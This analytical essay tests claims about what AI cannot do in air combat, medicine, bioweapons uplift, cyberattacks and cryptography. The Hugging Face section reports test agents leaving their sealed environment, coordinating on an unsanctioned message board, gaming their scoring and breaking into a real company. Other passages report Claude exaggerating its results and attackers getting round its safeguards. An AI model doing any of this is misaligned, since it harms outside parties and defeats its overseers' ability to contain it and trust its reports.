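The conditions favoured the program. Both sides had only guns. The simulator gave the program the exact positions of both aircraft, while the pilot had to look for his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The program also flew straight at him and fired head-on, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The result refutes the claim that software cannot outfly a good pilot in a simulator, but it does not test whether a pilot and a program together would beat a program alone, because DARPA did not enter such a team.

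The next tests used a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. AI programs first controlled it in December 2022. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a closing speed of roughly 1,900 kilometres an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. When the Air Force announced the tests in April 2024, it did not say who had won.

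DARPA wanted software to handle the manoeuvring so that the pilot could manage the wider battle. Later projects divided the work in a similar way. In May and June 2025 Centaur, a program by the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in three tests of long-range combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The US Air Force wants to fly combat drones alongside crewed fighters. Its first two prototypes first flew in August and October 2025, and by early 2026 mission software was being tested on both. In December 2025 an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 shot down a target drone over Australia while working with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft.

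In these projects, people have moved from flying the aircraft to directing it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* describes a similar shift in chess, where the point at which people add value can move as the engines improve. It is reasonable to expect the same in air combat, since choosing which targets matter involves more than geometry and reflexes. But the claim that a human directing the drones will beat drones alone is new and needs its own test. Nobody has published a comparison of the same drones with and without a human commander. Cowen's point about time suggests that a commander is most likely to help in planning a mission over several hours, not in a fight that lasts a minute.

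### Experiments with people and AI

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published the broadest comparison in 2024, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, each of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

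The result depended mainly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the pair did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Pairs also tended to do worse than the better partner alone when choosing between options. They did slightly better when creating something, such as a piece of text, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative tasks, and the gain may have been due to chance.

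These experiments mostly used software much weaker than today's. The average is therefore probably too favourable to pairs, because pairs lost to AI alone at tasks where AI outperformed people, and AI now outperforms people at more tasks.

In one of two later studies that tested language models, Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford gave difficult written cases to 50 doctors in 2024, half of them with access to GPT-4. Access barely improved the doctors' scores, but the model alone scored far higher. The table shows this result beside two of the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues included.

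| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written medical cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people using their ordinary methods. Those using the models often gave them too little information or did not follow their suggestions.

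The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models are better at asking for missing information, which should help untrained users. But it is not clear that this makes a person working with a model more likely to beat the model alone, because the models' own scores have risen too.

None of these experiments involved combat, where an enemy may be trying to fool the machine. The bird experiment shows that a person and a machine together can beat the machine alone when they make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is right. The same could happen in war if camouflage fools software but not people. An army that relies on such pairs needs to test them against new tricks and compare their results with those of the machine alone.

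### Accuracy and responsibility

Another reason to keep a human in a decision, besides better performance, is that somebody should be responsible for it. Deputy Secretary Work used both reasons in Brussels in April 2016. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he said that the strategy was about "making the human better" and promised that in the American conception humans would "always be the ones who make decisions on lethal force". He also admitted that a computer had beaten a master of go several years before the Pentagon expected it. Surprises of that kind could weaken the argument about performance, but they don't affect the argument about responsibility.

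The responsibility argument holds even if the accuracy argument fails, but a government that relies on it might have to accept slower weapons or more missed targets, because a person has to approve each attack. The government should acknowledge this rather than assume that the person makes the weapon more accurate. Otherwise, the first convincing test that the machine does better alone will look like a reason to remove the person.

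A person can fairly be held responsible for an attack only if they had the information and time to judge it and the authority to refuse. Without these, the operator becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This is one reason proposed agreements on human control need to specify more than a person pressing a button.

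### What supervision is worth

A supervisor who can only block attacks cannot cause a wrongful one, but can block a rightful one by mistake. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 attacks, 100 of them wrongful, and the supervisor blocks half of the wrongful ones and 2 per cent of the others. The supervisor then prevents 50 wrongful attacks and 18 rightful ones.

Now suppose a better machine makes only 10 wrongful recommendations in 1,000. The same supervisor prevents 5 wrongful attacks and blocks about 20 rightful ones. If every mistake counts equally, the supervisor now does more harm than good, despite being no worse at the job. Supervision is still worthwhile if a wrongful attack is more than four times as bad as a missed target, and most people would probably accept that when the target is a group of people in a town. They might not accept it for a missile defence system, where each rightful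 shot the supervisor blocks may let a warhead through. Work's exception for missile defence fits this reasoning, although wrongful shots in air defence also kill, as when a Patriot shot down a British jet in 2003.

The calculation assumes that the supervisor spots half of the machine's mistakes. People who trust a machine may spot far fewer. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed mammograms to 27 radiologists, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

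Brief training may not solve the problem. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat wary of it, but those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. Those who knew more made more balanced judgements.

People defer to machines more when they are short of time. Sources told +972 that Israeli intelligence staff spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli army said its analysts examined every target independently. If the sources are right, human approval added very little accuracy, and the staff probably could not take much responsibility for decisions they made in 20 seconds.

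An army can measure how much supervisors defer to a targeting system. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. During exercises, a military staff could insert known mistakes into the system's recommendations and record how many mistakes supervisors catch and how many good recommendations they reject. A supervisor who catches one mistake in ten would stop only one of the ten wrongful attacks in the second example.

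## Claims that AI gives no real help towards biological weapons

A government worried about bioterrorism wants to know whether a person does better with AI than without it. It has little interest in whether that person does better than the AI alone. In July 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might supply the knowledge that would-be attackers lacked. Others, such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng, thought fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". A government could not wait to see who was right, because a company cannot take back a model once it has let anyone download it.

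### What uplift means

Uplift is the added chance of success that AI gives a person over what they could do with other available means:

uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success with other means alone

Researchers often divide the two chances instead of subtracting them, which can make a small increase look large or a large one look small. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 is fourfold but adds only 0.3 percentage points. A rise from 50 to 80 per cent is only 1.6-fold but adds 30 points.

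A model can give out dangerous information and still provide no uplift, if the person could have found the same information in a library. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) therefore measures risk as improvement over existing resources, meaning the internet. A claim of "no uplift" is incomplete unless it specifies who is using the model, for what task, and what other resources they have.

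The alternatives that a model is compared with also change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial that compared the help a novice got from its new model with the help available from Kimi K3, an older one. That is a sensible way to decide whether to release one more model, but a series of such comparisons can hide a large total change. Suppose that the internet alone gives a 1 per cent chance of success and that each of five successive models adds one percentage point. The chance would rise sixfold, to 6 per cent, although no single release would look important.

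### RAND's red teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reports an experiment at RAND in which twelve teams of three people role-played groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Each member could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight specialists in biology or security then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

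Plans made with AI averaged 3.30 and those made without it 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 64 per cent of such experiments (p = 0.64). No team produced a plan that the specialists considered satisfactory. Mouton and his colleagues concluded that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond" what the models could help with.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only four of the twelve plans were made without AI. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the true effect could have been anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. A gain would have had to be about 1.4 points for the experiment to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. "No significant difference found" meant only that any benefit was probably smaller than 1.4 points.

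Differences between the people mattered more than access to AI. RAND ran three extra teams. Two that knew little about biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of any team, though fewer specialists judged its plan and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success on the biology mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. One of the two models refused many questions, so the experiment partly measured that model's safeguards.

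RAND's interim report in October 2023 led to headlines that chatbots could help plan attacks, and its final report led to headlines that they could not. RAND wrote in the abstract that the models "did not measurably change the risk", which is accurate but covers only what the study could measure. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting downloadable models for the time being. It thought the evidence was too thin to settle the matter either way, which is a better reading of a small study than concluding that there is no risk.

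### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, the same month as RAND's report. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five written questions, one on each stage of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

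Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that it was not statistically significant.

A trial with 25 people on each side has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Because OpenAI was testing several measures on several tasks, it also used a stricter threshold for significance to guard against chance results, which made real effects even harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without this correction. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the results were therefore more worrying than the company had suggested.

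Scientists usually set strict thresholds for statistical significance to avoid announcing discoveries that aren't real. But as OpenAI pointed out, when a trial is meant to warn of a danger, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm. A regulator would learn more from the range of effects that a trial cannot rule out than from whether its result was statistically significant.

Sceptics cited this early research to argue that the danger was speculative. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They judged that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but they also found the research methods immature, which makes that judgement less certain.

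### Designing a new virus

Chatbots mostly help people find and use existing knowledge. Other AI tools, trained on biological data, design new molecules. In March 2025 the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* assessed whether such tools could design proteins and toxins, make existing pathogens more harmful, or create a new virus. It found that they could design molecules but not a new virus. A virus's ability to spread depends on many interacting parts and on its host, and there was too little good data on this to train a model.

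Six months later Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues, at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, reported that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The Washington Post opinion article *AI just created a working virus. The U.S. isn’t prepared for that* presented this as a reason to prepare defences against entirely new pathogens.

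The experiment at least partly overturns the committee's broad statement that no existing tool could design a new virus. The viruses were new and they worked, although the researchers had used a known virus as a template. The experiment does not contradict the committee's formal conclusion, which was narrower and concerned agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential". Viruses of the kind the models designed cannot infect people, their genomes are among the smallest known, and the researchers had kept viruses that infect humans out of the models' original training data.

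The committee had also limited its judgement to current tools, but both models used in the experiment, Evo 1 and Evo 2, were already public when it reported. The researchers did give them further training. The committee's broad statement may therefore have been wrong, or very nearly wrong, when the committee made it, although nobody had yet tried the experiment that would have shown this.

### Outscoring virologists

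By then chatbots were doing very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, tests whether the taker can work out what has gone wrong in an experiment or what to do next. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

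In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but the institute then found that o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

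The experts had also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top team. AI soon did so, but when the institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, the median estimate for a similar disaster was again 0.3 per cent, so AI's result does not establish that the risk had increased fivefold. The first group may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 was.

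Speakers referred to the test throughout a House committee hearing on AI and biology, according to *2025 in Review* by SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the test. SecureBio added that nobody yet knows how test scores translate into real-world risk.

### The trials of 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest laboratory test so far, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus, using harmless materials. Half the participants had only the internet, while the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards turned off.

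Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

With so few successes, the trial could not reliably detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant effect. If AI had tripled them, the chance was 73 per cent. There were signs that AI helped somewhat. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI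 enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concluded that there was probably no large effect.

This time the specialists had expected too much of AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a success rate of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, forecasting 40 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without.

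On a computer, AI made a much bigger difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the models often did better still by themselves. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17 per cent, so the novices still got most answers wrong. (The figure of 4.16 comes from a statistical model, not from dividing those two percentages.)

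The other controlled trials, described below, show a similar pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists most of them.

| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | On paper | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Novices | On paper | 2.53 times the score without AI |
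| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | On a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | In a laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot study, 2025 | 10 people | In a laboratory | AI group ahead, but too few people to be sure |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | In a laboratory | 5.2 per cent succeeded with AI, 6.6 per cent without |

The claim that AI gives no real help has therefore proved false for written and computer work. The claim that AI does not greatly help novices in a laboratory held for the models of mid-2025. Nobody has published a comparable trial of the much stronger models of late 2026.

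Official assessments in 2026 showed more concern than the laboratory results alone would suggest. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes a "fundamental shift" in what AI could do in biology since the previous report. Developers had also become more cautious. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI classified its ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in biology because it might meaningfully help novices, and developers now add safeguards when they cannot rule out such help.

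### Hands-on skill and materials

The sceptics' remaining argument is that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, and a chatbot supplies none of these. The history of terrorism gives this argument some support. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about fifty years, and the median number of deaths was zero. OpenAI found that dangerous information was already easy to get online, and concluded that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of access to laboratories and expertise.

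However, the historical record is less reassuring than it looks. One of the best-known failures was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists. Mouton and his colleagues attributed its failure to a poor understanding of the bacterium it was using, and AI might be able to correct that sort of mistake.

Tacit knowledge also covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to causing harm need only the basic skills, which American universities teach to many thousands of students every year.

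The results of the laboratory trial partly support both sides. More than half of the novices who had only the internet kept cells alive and growing, which biologists had thought people needed a mentor to learn. But few completed the whole sequence, even though the organisers provided the laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

A later analysis suggests that poor choices of materials and method contributed to the failures, along with a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the notebooks and AI conversations from one difficult task. Participants began by choosing materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and his colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination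 that could work, and that the models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people finished the task, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29, so the manual part was probably easier than it had seemed. However, the 29 may also have been more able than the others, which would make that part look easier than it was. The models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that the earlier models made.

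AI can also improve laboratory procedures themselves. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that changes suggested by GPT-5 made one common procedure 79 times as efficient. This does not show that a novice could carry out the procedure, but a higher yield may leave more room for clumsy work.

Materials are a more lasting obstacle, since a chatbot cannot supply them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that somebody still has to make and test any design that AI produces. It also reports a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that the tools for screening orders would miss. The strength of this obstacle therefore depends on how well suppliers check their customers and orders, which governments can influence.

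If novices are held back by a lack of practical skill, AI may help most those who already have it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with some university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 tests of its Mythos model are consistent with this. Biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on written plans when they had AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet, though even the best plans had flaws. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says that in September the company described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Those cases do not measure how much Claude helped, but they involved trained people, whom the large laboratory trial left out. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial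 of how much AI helps experienced biologists with laboratory work.

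## Claims that AI cannot carry out cyberattacks or break codes

Sceptics in cybersecurity have said that AI can assist with parts of an attack but cannot carry out a whole one, or that it cannot find weaknesses that human experts have missed. They have seldom said that it gives attackers no help, because hackers do nearly everything on a computer, where AI can act as well as advise. A would-be bioterrorist with a chatbot, by contrast, still has to do the laboratory work by hand. Whether cyberattacks need skilled people affects defence planning, because if they do, the number of those people limits the number of serious attacks, and otherwise the limit is computing power, which anyone with money can buy.

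### Two British forecasts

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, made the most carefully worded claims. In its first forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the agency expected AI to help attackers mainly with deceptive emails and research on their targets. It said more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". Finding flaws in software, writing programs to exploit them and moving between computers inside a network would "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term. The agency expected AI to give novices no help with moving through a network, and even the most capable states very little.

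This forecast has two horizons. "Before 2025" ends on 31 December 2024, but the full assessment covered "the next two years", which ended in January 2026. The NCSC was more helpful than most advisers who told governments what AI could not do, because it also stated its main assumption, that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and told readers to keep that assumption under review.

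In May 2025 the NCSC extended its forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027 and that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop". It thought the most important development would be AI that helped people find and exploit software flaws. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

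On the shared scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent. The NCSC was therefore telling ministers that a fully automated attack had about a three in ten chance of happening, which is too high to ignore. The sentence about skilled people has no such qualifier, and neither forecast defined "advanced".

AI developers had made similar claims about their own products. In March 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was less effective than existing tools at finding new software flaws. The claim applied only to that model at that time, and it was probably right.

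### DARPA's contests

DARPA has twice held public contests to see how much of a hacker's work a machine can do alone. In August 2016, seven programs competed in Las Vegas to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair their own copies and attack their rivals', without human help. The winner, Mayhem, earned its developers $2 million. It then competed against 14 teams of human hackers and came last. The results suggested at the time that a machine could do the whole job in a simplified setting, but much less well than experts.

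The second contest ended in August 2025. This time the programs combined language models with older tools, and the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software. The seven finalists found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. In the semi-final a year earlier, the programs had found 37 per cent. The average cost was about $152 per task, far less than a human specialist would charge.

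The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and that the programs' maintainers had overlooked. This refutes the claim that AI cannot find what experts have missed. That claim had already been shown false in November 2024, when Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, one of the most widely used databases.

Google's success came within the NCSC's shorter forecast period, but it does not show that the first forecast was wrong. That forecast was about attackers, and Big Sleep was a defensive project run by some of the best specialists in the field. The success does show that the forecast would not hold for much longer, because attackers could find flaws the same way once they had a similar program.

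### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. It called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. In December Logan Graham, who led the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, testified before a House of Representatives committee.

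Many security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's report. The company had not published the technical traces that defenders normally use to check such a report and look for the same attackers in their own networks. Some critics thought ordinary automated tools could have done much of what the report described. Others pointed out that a company selling AI benefits when people believe its product is powerful. China denied involvement.

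The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is also hard to interpret. If a program sends thousands of requests and a person makes five decisions, the person takes a tiny share of the actions but perhaps does most of the thinking. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check the results.

Even if entirely accurate, the report is consistent with the NCSC's May 2025 forecast, because skilled people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It fits the January 2024 forecast less well. The NCSC had expected attackers to need good training data of their own to use AI in sophisticated operations, but by September 2025, when Anthropic detected the campaign, this group apparently needed only a commercial model and a way round its safeguards.

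### Tests and warnings in 2026

Official tests soon showed that a model could complete a long attack in a laboratory. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. The exercise had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed all the steps in three out of ten attempts, and no earlier model had done so even once. However, the simulated network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test did not show that the model could take over a defended network.

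Anthropic gave Mythos first to selected defenders. According to Defense One (2026), the programme grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Red teams at the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American codebreaking agency, also used the model until they lost access. Its use by these teams, which attack their own side's systems to test them, suggests that experts found it useful.

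Governments changed their warnings accordingly. On 22 June, 13 months after the NCSC's forecast to 2027, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned organisations about attacks using the most advanced AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

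In August more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or computer security, so they had a commercial interest in raising the alarm. A few days later OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company would at first limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction.

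### The break-in at Hugging Face

By then AI agents had attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models.

The evaluator METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. One of them, Greenblatt, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on the exercises, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face,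 apparently mainly to learn how their work was being scored.

No human attacker chose the target, approved the steps or checked the results. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in. But the NCSC had said that attackers would need skilled people, and OpenAI's staff were not attacking anyone.

The case is less general than it looks because OpenAI supplied the models and the computing power for more than a thousand agents, which few criminals could have afforded. The attack does seem "advanced", since it was a multi-day operation by hundreds of cooperating agents against a technology company. Someone could argue otherwise because the NCSC never defined the word, but anyone who now asks for a harder target is making a new claim.

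### What people assumed about codebreaking

Software flaws are mistakes that programmers can correct. A weakness in a code's mathematics is more serious, because it affects every program that uses the code correctly.

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Any computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. RSA encryption depends on this difficulty, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem of the same kind. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so governments are replacing these systems with "post-quantum" ones that use other mathematics.

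Officials seldom said outright that AI could not break codes, but their timetables depended on something close to it. The American government had given federal agencies until 2035 to replace their old encryption systems. That date was reasonable if the only serious danger was a quantum computer, which nobody had yet built at the necessary size, but less so if someone might find a better attack using ordinary computers. In June 2026 an executive order moved the deadline to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

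The evidence had seemed to support the assumption. In earlier tests, language models had apparently been unable to match human researchers in cryptography, according to a news report reposted by Human Progress. But on 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos to find two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and was 200 to 1,000 times as fast as the best earlier attack. Neither attack affected any system in use.

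Other people can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the program to see whether it recovers the secret keys. An attack that is faster than earlier ones but would still take far too long to finish is harder to verify, because experts have to check the reasoning instead. Even so, the claim that AI could not match human cryptographers was no longer tenable by the end of July.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

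Two sets of findings then became public within a week, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The attack was not practical, but according to Otto, Anthropic said it was now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the standards, announced that it remained confident in them (NIST 2026).

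The second set is still secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up the move to post-quantum systems.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed part of the story in a joint statement with OpenAI, writing that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, instead of several years later.

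The companies did not name the affected systems or say how much faster the new attacks were, whether anyone could use them in practice, or how much of the work the models had done by themselves. The last omission matters because helping an expert find a weakness and finding one alone would disprove different claims about what AI cannot do.

Outsiders have tried to work out the details. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the guidance that the secret might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company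 Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Some of these accounts may be compatible, because cryptographers call a system "broken" when any attack beats the best one its designers allowed for. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a hypothetical new attack took 2¹¹⁰, it would be about 262,000 times as fast, and a cryptographer would call the curve broken. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to finish the attack.

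A weakness can justify urgency even if nobody can exploit it yet, since spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. There is danger if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the system > years until someone can break it

Suppose a ministry's files must stay secret for ten years and replacing its systems will take four. If the first practical attack is 20 years away, the ministry has six years to spare. If AI speeds up progress and the attack is only nine years away, the ministry is already five years late. The government's reassurance and its call for haste can therefore both be right.

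### How the claims did

| Claim | Who made it, and for how long | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are unlikely to make advanced use of AI | NCSC, January 2024, until 2025 | Held, as far as is publicly known |
| Finding flaws and moving through networks rely on human expertise | NCSC, January 2024, "near term" | Partly overturned in 2025, if Anthropic's report is right |
| A fully automated advanced attack is unlikely | NCSC, May 2025, to 2027 | The event happened in July 2026, if that attack was advanced |
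| Skilled people must stay in the loop | NCSC, May 2025, to 2027 | Overturned in July 2026 |
| AI will matter most for finding and exploiting flaws | NCSC, May 2025, to 2027 | About right so far |
| AI cannot find software flaws that experts missed | Common assumption, no horizon | Overturned by November 2024 |
| AI cannot match human cryptographers | Common assumption, no horizon | Overturned by July 2026 |
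| AI cannot break encryption in use | Implied by official timetables | Weaknesses found, no practical attack made public |

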